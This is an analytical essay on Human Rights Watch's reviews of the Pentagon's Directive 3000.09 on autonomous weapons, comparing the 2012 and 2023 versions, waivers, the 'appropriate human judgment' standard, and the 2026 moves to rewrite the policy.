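# Human Rights Watch's response to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

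## The 2012 directive and the ban Human Rights Watch wanted

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which took effect on 21 November 2012. No government had announced a policy on such weapons before. A revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments to end them, reviewed both versions jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (the Clinic). Both times the reviewers gave the Pentagon some credit but called for a treaty, which the Pentagon cannot create by directive.

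The Department of Defense's *DoDD Standards* limits directives to setting policy, assigning responsibility and delegating authority inside the department. Directives rank below statute because Pentagon policy documents exist to carry out federal law and presidential orders, as the department's *DoD Issuances Website* explains. Congress does not vote on a directive, no foreign government signs it, and the Pentagon can rewrite or cancel it. The 2012 directive bound the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which carried out its own drone strikes, and it did not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

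### November 2012

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012) on 19 November, two days before the directive. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both Human Rights Watch and the Clinic, wrote the 50-page report with two Clinic students, and Steve Goose, director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, edited it. *Losing Humanity* called on all states to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons" by treaty, and to pass national bans as well. It said that the weapons did not yet exist but that some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) described the report as the first major publication on the subject by a nongovernmental organisation. The politics blog Duck of Minerva noted the same day that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and philosophers,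 had already proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010, and that the campaign group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012.

In the report, Human Rights Watch mainly argued that a machine could not follow two rules in the laws of war. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and they must hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. Telling a civilian from a fighter out of uniform often depends on reading intentions. For example, if a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier, a robot might register one person charging and two armed individuals. Weighing civilian harm against military gain is a subjective judgment that changes with each situation, and Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could program a robot to make it. It also argued that robots feel no compassion and never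 refuse a dictator's order, that leaders may go to war more readily when their own troops stay at home, and that neither the commander, the programmer nor the manufacturer could fairly answer for an unlawful killing that none of them chose. The claim about telling civilians from combatants is partly a forecast about technology, so better machines could weaken it, but they would do much less to weaken the argument about blame.

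The directive was probably not the Pentagon's answer to all this, though several early commentators read it that way. The department had convened a group to start drafting in the spring of 2011, according to ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, a September 2013 article by ICRAC member Mark Gubrud. Paul Scharre, who in 2023 published a commentary on the replacement directive, led the group. The department also faced opposing pressure from the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, which urged it in the summer of 2012 to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in its notice of the new policy.

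The 2012 directive sorted weapons into classes and gave each class a set of uses that could go through the ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons could apply any kind of force, lethal force included.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons could defend crewed vehicles, ships and bases against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, but could not select humans as targets.
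- Autonomous weapons in general could apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, and only against equipment.

Any other use needed senior review, the extra sign-off by top officials.

### Two vocabularies

The 2012 directive's glossary distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find, track and rank potential targets, cue the operator and time the shot,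 provided that a person decides what to attack.

*Losing Humanity* used older terms that classify weapons by the human's place in the loop. A weapon with a human *in* the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* matched the directive's semi-autonomous category to in the loop, operator-supervised to on the loop, and autonomous to out of the loop.

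The directive's "autonomous" corresponds only loosely to Human Rights Watch's "fully autonomous." The directive's term includes every supervised system, however attentive the supervisor. Human Rights Watch's term covers out-of-the-loop weapons and those with too little supervision to matter, for instance because the operator has no time to override the computer or because one person is supervising a swarm of dozens of aircraft. A supervised weapon whose alert operator has ample time to intervene is therefore autonomous under the directive but not fully autonomous by Human Rights Watch's definition.

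The Pentagon's test has a practical advantage, because engineers can check a design for an override. Whether the override gives an operator real control depends on the operator's workload and how many seconds there are to react, and Human Rights Watch admitted that it could not yet draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. The two positions are also somewhat closer than they look, because an override that nobody could use before the damage was done would arguably fail the directive's own definition of supervision.

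The mismatch confused readers from the start. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who writes for the Duck of Minerva, concluded that the Pentagon was imagining more autonomy than anything in *Losing Humanity*, because some of its autonomous weapons would have no human override. That seems to be a misreading, because a weapon that nobody can override is out of the loop in Human Rights Watch's sense, and such weapons were the report's central concern. The 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means.

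Three weapons show how the schemes work in practice.

| Weapon | Under the 2012 directive | Under *Losing Humanity* |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Semi-autonomous; ordinary approval | In the loop; outside the ban |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | Operator-supervised autonomous; ordinary approval when it defends a crewed ship | "Automatic"; outside the ban |
| Munition that hunts its own targets | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target group; otherwise autonomous, with senior review for lethal use | Out of the loop if no human approves the target; inside the ban |

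The drone is the easy case, because a person decides to fire.

Munitions that hunt for their own targets are hard to place in either scheme. *Losing Humanity* describes the Israeli Harpy, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, which flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys the source with an explosive warhead. Human Rights Watch listed it among the "precursors" on the ground that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force, but its own description sounds like a weapon with humans out of the loop from the moment of launch.

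The Pentagon's 2012 directive counts "fire and forget" munitions, such as homing missiles, as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones an operator selected. Gubrud objected in ICRAC's article that such a missile is fully autonomous once launched, and that the directive puts no limit on how sophisticated the seeker may be. He was thinking of small missiles that Lockheed Martin was developing for the Air Force and the Army in the mid-2000s, which would search an area for tanks, rocket launchers, radars or people. Both programmes were cancelled, and Gubrud could not tell from the directive whether such a weapon would count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The classification matters because the directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to kill people without senior review.

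### Why missile defence stayed outside the ban

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. It detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at them. The Navy describes it as "autonomously performing its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". It therefore appears to be an autonomous weapon that had been in service for three decades by 2012.

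Human Rights Watch classed the Phalanx, its land-based version C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome as "automatic" rather than autonomous, a distinction it borrowed from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic system runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, whereas an autonomous robot operates in open and unstructured surroundings. The three systems also seemed less dangerous to civilians because they were stationary, defensive and aimed at munitions. In the 2013 review, Human Rights Watch observed that the Pentagon had reached a similar result in a different way, by setting lighter rules for supervised weapons used in local defence.

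The exemption is sensible policy, and a campaign to take missile defences away from ships would have failed, but it is harder to defend as a definition. *Losing Humanity* quotes the military analyst P. W. Singer, who wrote that a C-RAM operator has half a second to veto the machine and that few will do so. By Human Rights Watch's own test, such limited supervision should make the C-RAM effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon. It falls outside the ban because of its kind of target and orderly setting, not because of the human role. Nor are the targets of such defences always munitions. The Phalanx can also fire at aircraft, and later models at helicopters and small boats, all of which may have people in them. Human Rights Watch knew the risk and asked for further study of automatic defences, recalling that in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the computerised Aegis combat system, shot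 down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians.

### First verdicts

Opponents of a ban welcomed the directive most warmly. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, wrote in *DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"* (2012), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, that he and his co-author Matthew Waxman were pleased with it. They had argued that weapons would become autonomous gradually, so any fixed prohibition would draw an arbitrary line, and the directive's repeated reviews fit that view. Anderson expected other countries to follow the same approach.

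Human Rights Watch's response was friendlier than one might expect. Tom Malinowski, its Washington director, replied to the two professors in a letter on 5 December. He wrote that the directive "prohibits, for now" lethal operations by fully autonomous systems, and he took it as a sign that military leaders were themselves uneasy about delegating war to machines. *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (Anderson and Waxman, 2012) includes the full letter.

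ICRAC's Gubrud was warier. In his first reading, *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), he summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." He liked the decision to treat supervised weapons as autonomous. But he noted that the policy did not rule out weapons that hunt people, and he expected the worst arms-race pressure to come from machines fighting machines, which it permitted. Carpenter, writing on the Duck of Minerva, doubted that the line between machines and people would hold in practice, since destroying a generator could kill dialysis patients. She thought the directive's requirement for legal review would force the Pentagon to engage with the campaigners' arguments. Gubrud replied in the comments that it would not, and that the department would say it had approved no such weapons and did not intend to use them where civilians were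 at risk.

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic published their full review in April 2013, shortly before the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch initially coordinated. The review called the directive "a positive step" that "does not resolve the moral, legal, and practical problems". The reviewers credited the Pentagon with admitting that these weapons could fail and harm civilians, and with holding back from lethal use for the time being. They objected that officials could waive the limits, the policy would lapse within ten years, realistic testing might be impossible, nobody had defined the "appropriate" level of human judgment, exports remained possible, and the CIA was exempt. They also doubted that voluntary restraint would survive if rivals deployed such weapons first. They wanted the United States to make the restrictions permanent and absolute,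 and then lead other states to a treaty.

The review was too generous in two respects. It credited the directive with a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. That phrase does not appear in the directive, and an operator-supervised gun fires without waiting for a command. The review also called the policy "in effect a moratorium", which Human Rights Watch strengthened in its news release to "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". The new campaign, Stop Killer Robots, repeated both descriptions in *New US policy*. The magazine *Wired* had gone further, promising in a headline that a human would always decide when a robot kills you. Gubrud (2015) later cited that headline as a typical misreading.

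Gubrud asked the Pentagon, and a spokesman told him that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". By September 2013, in ICRAC's article, Gubrud was calling the policy "full speed ahead". He wrote that military lawyers had objected to autonomous weapons at a meeting in 2003, and that developers now had an official way around such objections. The directive supports him to the extent that no clause forbids a lethal autonomous weapon outright. But Human Rights Watch was right that the default was against such a weapon, which could not go ahead without the signatures of two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. How much of a restriction this was depended on how hard those signatures would be to get.

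## Senior review, waivers and how long the limits last

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required three senior officials to approve any weapon outside the ordinary uses listed in section 4(c). Under section 4(d), they had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use.

Enclosure 3 to the directive lists what the three officials had to check. Before development, they had to confirm that the design allowed for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and kept the risk from failures low. The weapon also had to finish an attack in the time its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. The officials needed a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests as well. Before fielding, they had to check how the weapon performed in its tests, how well its operators knew it, whether the operators understood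 the controls, and what the final legal review concluded.

In "cases of urgent military operational need", the same three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive all of this except the legal review. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch treated senior review as a waiver and the urgent-need clause as a "loophole within this loophole". Calling senior review a waiver is misleading, because it adds scrutiny that ordinary weapons never get. The objection to the urgent-need clause is stronger, because the directive does not define urgent need.

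Human Rights Watch went too far, though, in concluding that only the legal review would remain mandatory. Read literally, the waiver covers only the checklist in Enclosure 3. The general duty to test every weapon and section 4(d), which requires three approvals, are elsewhere in the directive. But Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the clause, read it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as allowing the whole approval process to be waived.

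### What changed in 2023

The 2023 directive kept both stages of review but changed the reviewers (the Pentagon had split its acquisition and technology post in two in 2018). It also widened the exemptions and loosened the waiver.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
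| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | Senior review | Ordinary approval if it targets equipment |
| Autonomous weapon that selects people | Senior review | Senior review |
| Who can request a waiver | The three reviewers, apparently together | Any one of four officials |
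| What a waiver can lift | The Enclosure 3 checklist, except the legal review | The whole checklist and the approvals themselves |

Scharre noticed that the list of officials who can request a waiver uses "and" in the 2012 directive but "or" in the 2023 one. The waiver clause also no longer makes an exception for legal review. Lawyers must still examine every weapon, because a separate paragraph in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a plain-text copy of the same directive, requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch described the waiver as a loophole carried over from 2012, which understates how much the Pentagon had widened it.

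Other changes made senior review harder to overlook. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive left programme offices unsure how to start a review or whom to ask, and the acquisition process had no formal step for it. Under the new directive, requests go to the Under Secretary for Policy, and an office that claims an exemption should document its reasons before development and again before fielding.

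A one-page flow chart takes officials through four questions:

- Is the weapon purely semi-autonomous, or does an earlier approval already cover it?
- Is it a supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or bases by attacking equipment?
- Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

A system can go through ordinary approval if the answer to any of the four questions is yes. If all four answers are no, it goes to senior review, and if the reviewers refuse, the instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

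The directive also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It advises programme offices on whether they need a review and supports the reviewers, but does not vote. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the group's job was to "put the paper package together", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

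Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, thought project managers would take the clearer procedure as permission to proceed. Human Rights Watch, drawing on Klare, warned that the procedure might speed up the development of autonomous weapons. That is possible, but a review also fails to protect civilians if nobody knows how to start it.

The most useful addition is probably the rule on modified weapons. An approved weapon now needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. A weapon that becomes autonomous through an upgrade also needs senior review, unless an exemption covers it. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that this could address an old complaint that armed drones escaped proper review because they began as unarmed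 surveillance aircraft. But the directive sets no threshold for "substantially", which will matter for weapons whose software changes often.

### Two weapons under both versions

A gun on an uncrewed patrol boat might pick out and shoot down attacking drones while an operator on another ship watches and can stop it. Under the 2012 rules this gun would have needed senior review, because the exemption for supervised weapons covered only crewed platforms and bases. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against "materiel targets", its term for equipment, so the gun can now go through ordinary approval. The change is partly reasonable, since shooting down a drone endangers few people and the same gun on a crewed ship was already exempt. But an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to switch the gun off by hand if it malfunctions.

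The exemption also covers much more than guns that shoot down drones. A supervised weapon on a crewed ship is exempt only for "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks, but Scharre noticed that no such condition applies to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies could get an autonomous cannon for self-defence, wander near an enemy tank formation and fight it without senior approval. The exemption would apply even though the tanks had people inside, because the weapon would be targeting only equipment.

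A small drone that searches a valley for armed men and attacks the ones it finds would have needed senior review under the 2012 directive, with or without a human supervisor, because the exemption for supervised weapons excluded human targets. It would still need review under the 2023 version, which exempts autonomous weapons only if they target equipment. Neither version forbids the drone. The reviewers can approve it, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. If an operator first picks out a particular group of men for it to attack, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

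Human Rights Watch's 2023 review mislabelled one of these categories, describing the exempt systems for local defence as "semi-autonomous". The directive classes them as "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems", which choose their own targets. The error weakened Human Rights Watch's case by making the exemption sound narrower than it is. The review did not discuss the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles, although it complained in general terms that the Pentagon had loosened the rules for weapons aimed at equipment.

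### The moratorium and the missing reviews

The drone in the valley is also a problem for Human Rights Watch's description of the 2012 directive as "in effect a moratorium". A moratorium would have required officials to refuse lethal autonomous weapons for some period, whereas section 4(d) let them approve one at any time. In January 2023 Horowitz told reporters that the new version of the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and the same was true of the 2012 version.

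The default against lethal autonomous weapons bound commanders, who could not use a weapon outside the listed purposes without specific approval. Such weapons stayed out of service as long as nobody applied for that approval. By 2023 Human Rights Watch had in effect accepted the Pentagon's reading, since it complained that the new directive "does not absolutely prohibit" any autonomous weapon.

"Moratorium" might still have described what happened in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

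The last clear public statement seems to be the one from 2022. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an unnamed official said that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, but that he could not comment on individual systems. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the review.

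The Pentagon may have gone ten years without a review for reasons other than restraint. Breaking Defense pointed out that the Pentagon might have waived the review for some weapons. Research and field experiments do not count as formal development, and in early 2023 some of the most advanced programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. Some offices may have classed their weapons as semi-autonomous, or not realised that they were supposed to ask for a review.

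Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right, so Human Rights Watch's call for transparency is one of its most practical demands. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews and waivers each year without naming any weapons.

### Exports and other agencies

Both versions of the directive allow foreign sales of autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's existing rules on technology security and disclosure. Human Rights Watch warned in 2013 that exported weapons could reach abusive leaders, who would no longer have to fear that their soldiers would refuse to fire on their own people. In 2023 it objected that the directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation" of such weapons. That is nearly right as a description of the text. The Under Secretary for Policy must approve the Pentagon's position on sales, but neither version adds a test specific to autonomy or requires senior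 review for export.

The objection about the CIA is also sound, but the Pentagon could not have met it because its directives cannot bind the CIA. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this in 2013 and asked for a wider US government policy. Ten years later it noted that no such policy existed, and that nothing governed autonomous weapons in policing or border control either.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, applies to agencies outside the Pentagon. It is addressed to the director of the CIA and the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, and requires agencies with a national security role to bring their policies into line with it. But it is a policy on AI in general and contains no rule of its own about weapons that select their targets.

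### Expiry and the 2026 rewrite

NSPM-11 also revived the question of how long the limits would last. Under section 7, the 2012 directive would expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. Human Rights Watch feared in 2013 that officials would let the directive lapse or replace it with a weaker one, especially if other countries deployed autonomous weapons first.

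The policy did not lapse, and on 8 May 2017 the Department of Defense issued an amended version without the expiry clause. The department called the changes administrative. Human Rights Watch later wrote that the Pentagon had reissued the policy in 2017 for another five years, but the amended text sets no five-year limit. The 2023 directive has no expiry date of its own either, but a general rule requires the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 release to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy".

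The broader worry about temporary limits has held up better. The Pentagon widened the exemptions in 2023 on its own authority, and three years later the White House ordered another rewrite. Its memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive, until 3 September 2026. It also requires a review every year. The new version has to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", although the same policy requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. One of the memorandum's stated reasons, that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, is close to the pressure from rivals that Human Rights Watch had predicted.

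Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a single incident might lose the United States access to bases or airspace in allied countries. Adversaries would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He treats the 2023 directive as a set of "rigorous procedures" worth protecting, though Human Rights Watch had called it inadequate.

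Gallego had heard nothing by the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is not reassuring, because the directive does not require a human operator in the loop.

There is still a reasonable case for an update. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz, by then out of government, wrote that people had already expected one and that it made sense given the pace of technological change. He added that the public would benefit from a clearer text, but that everything depended on the substance. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy in this field could be outdated within six months. Yearly review suits such a technology better than a ten-year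 cycle, but it also gives each Secretary a chance every year to loosen the rules.

Congress could limit that freedom. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. Under the draft:

- Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it.
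- The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository.
- AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The wording largely follows a Democratic bill, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. If enacted, it would largely answer the complaint about temporary limits, because the Pentagon could no longer drop the review by itself. It would fall short of the ban Human Rights Watch wants, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would do much of the checking.

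Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author and a former AI official at the National Security Agency, also wanted legislation, but proposed that Congress put the revised rules into law once the Pentagon had issued them. His plan would lock in whatever Hegseth signs, rather than the 2023 procedure in the Senate draft. When NOTUS reported in June, the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

The September deadline passed, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new directive by early December 2026. It is unclear whether Human Rights Watch has responded to NSPM-11. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

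## Human judgment, human control and the meaning of failure

Senior review applies only to some autonomous weapons, but the directive's central standard applies to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is also harder to set aside than the review, because the urgent-need waiver in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not apply to paragraph 1.2.a, which contains the duty to design for human judgment.

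Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". In 2013 Human Rights Watch praised the emphasis on judgment, which soldiers need in order to tell combatants from civilians, but asked what level of it would be enough. It admitted that a concrete definition was difficult at that stage but thought the Pentagon would need one if it pursued more autonomy. In 2023 Human Rights Watch repeated the complaint and added that the directive did not make clear who would decide.

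The directive partly specifies who decides. For weapons that need senior review, the three reviewers decide. For all weapons, the heads of the armed services must design for human judgment and certify that operators are trained to exercise it. But the directive gives these officials no standard to apply, so two services could make very different arrangements and both comply.

The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. As Tan recounts, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. A US government paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), called "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. These differences are a good reason to avoid a single rule for torpedoes and tanks, but a poor reason for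 the directive to omit worked examples.

### One operator, twelve weapons

As an example, Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons could meet the directive's standard. The directive sets no limit on the number of weapons per operator, but it requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand, with clear feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

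Suppose the twelve weapons are guns that protect a group of uncrewed boats, and all of them pick targets at once. If the operator needs five seconds to check each target, the operator doesn't reach the twelfth target for almost a minute. That delay may be acceptable if only incoming drones are nearby, but the twelfth gun could hit a passing ferry long before the operator looks. Guns that the operator cannot stop in time might not count as operator-supervised, and would then need senior review. They would not necessarily fail the judgment standard, though, because the Pentagon counts judgment that people exercise before the firing starts.

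Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, shows how early that judgment can come. For the Phalanx gun, he finds it in the commander's decision to authorise the weapon and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic. He then imagines an air-to-air missile that searches for a target after launch and that nobody can overrule, and says the commander who authorised force and the operator who launched the missile have supplied the judgment. He reasons similarly about a future uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers, and holds the commander who sent it accountable.

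By this reasoning, one operator could manage twelve weapons, or a hundred. Horowitz writes that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force", but every military operation already meets that standard, so it cannot be used to rule out a bad weapon. His example of an autonomous tank is more helpful. He expects such a tank to have a narrow mission and a lot of human oversight, because ground combat involves so many situations and kinds of target. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. The Pentagon could answer much of Human Rights Watch's question by putting that rule in the directive.

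### Judgment or control

Human Rights Watch prefers the term "meaningful human control", which many governments and campaigners use for the minimum human role that the law should require. In 2023 it argued that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An officer who thinks carefully before launching a weapon has exercised judgment, but she has little control if she can't then influence what it attacks.

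The US government has consistently opposed the phrase. According to Horowitz, it implies closer supervision than many precision-guided weapons have, let alone unguided ones. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains that "judgment" means human involvement in the broader decisions of how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

The comparison with existing weapons is a good answer to a demand for constant supervision, but a weaker one to a demand that a person choose the target. A pilot cannot call back a bomb but did choose its target. Horowitz's missile finds its own target. He treats this as only a matter of a smarter seeker, but it is the feature that critics object to.

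Tan finds Human Rights Watch's term, "meaningful human control," as ambiguous as the Pentagon's standard, and the 2023 review uses it repeatedly without defining it. "Meaningful" is no easier than "appropriate" to apply to the operator with twelve weapons. The bigger disagreement is about what should happen to weapons that fall short, which Human Rights Watch wants the law to forbid.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 might narrow the gap. It keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its requirements are much closer to Human Rights Watch's idea of human control. According to the Arms Control Association, they include a way for operators to intervene and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Horowitz's missile would seem not to meet these requirements because nobody can overrule it after launch.

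### A human "in the loop"

Others shared Human Rights Watch's mistaken belief that the directive requires a human in the loop. Horowitz calls this belief a myth and writes that the directive omits those words intentionally. He has an interest in defending a policy that his own office rewrote, but the text supports him. The Congressional Research Service does too, noting that a number of news reports have wrongly said that US policy prohibits autonomous weapons.

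Under the 2012 directive, only semi-autonomous weapons could target people with ordinary approval, so a deliberate attack on people required a person in the loop unless senior officials approved an exception. Human Rights Watch would have been right to claim this much, but it mistook the default for a requirement without exceptions.

Some Pentagon leaders have made the same mistake. Horowitz recalls that a senior Air Force official spoke of a commitment to "meaningful human control". Horowitz would drop talk of loops, because "human in the loop" can mean either the weapon's operator or the commander who approved the mission. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. He worries that the mistaken belief in a requirement discourages the armed forces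 from building weapons that the policy allows. It could also harm Human Rights Watch's cause, because people who think the requirement exists have no reason to campaign for one.

### Four changes of wording

At the briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, the unnamed Pentagon official also took questions about the directive's wording. Human Rights Watch used its notes from the briefing in its 2023 review, where it objected to four changes in particular.

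| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | "shall" | "will" |
| Enemy takeover of a weapon | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target | Force "against" such people or objects |

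Human Rights Watch argued that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" suggests something is certain to happen. The official replied that this was not "an intentional change" and that the department's style guide had required it. The Pentagon is clearly right. Human Rights Watch's own footnote quotes the guide's instruction, "Do not use 'shall'", and the 2023 directive still uses "must" for senior approvals and for what legal reviews have to cover.

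The Pentagon deleted the word "control", which Human Rights Watch noted US diplomats had repeatedly objected to in talks on autonomous weapons. The official said the Pentagon had removed it "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. He said it was "cleaner" to focus on judgment. His explanation largely confirms Human Rights Watch's suspicion that the Pentagon was avoiding the word on purpose.

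But the deletion removed little protection. The phrase Human Rights Watch quoted was about an enemy seizing the weapon, not how closely its own operator controls it. The 2023 directive still requires designers and testers to guard against interference by unauthorised parties, which is, if anything, a broader danger than a complete takeover. It also keeps the word "control" where it matters most for the human role, in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which still requires that "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets.

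Human Rights Watch, again drawing on Klare, called "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure" and counted six uses of the newer phrase in the 2023 directive and none in the 2012 one. Its review doesn't mention a reply from the official on this point. The new phrase is weaker, and the directive does not define "sufficient". But the opening sentence of the section on testing still uses "ensure", and the directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. "Sufficient confidence" also describes more accurately what a test can provide. Human Rights Watch itself argued in 2013 that testing could not guarantee a weapon's behaviour.

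The new definition of "unintended engagement" could matter more, because the directive's stated purpose is to make failures that lead to such engagements rarer and less harmful. Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would now count only attacks on the wrong target and ignore other unintended harm. The official answered that the aim was to broaden the definition to cover anything a weapon targeted by mistake.

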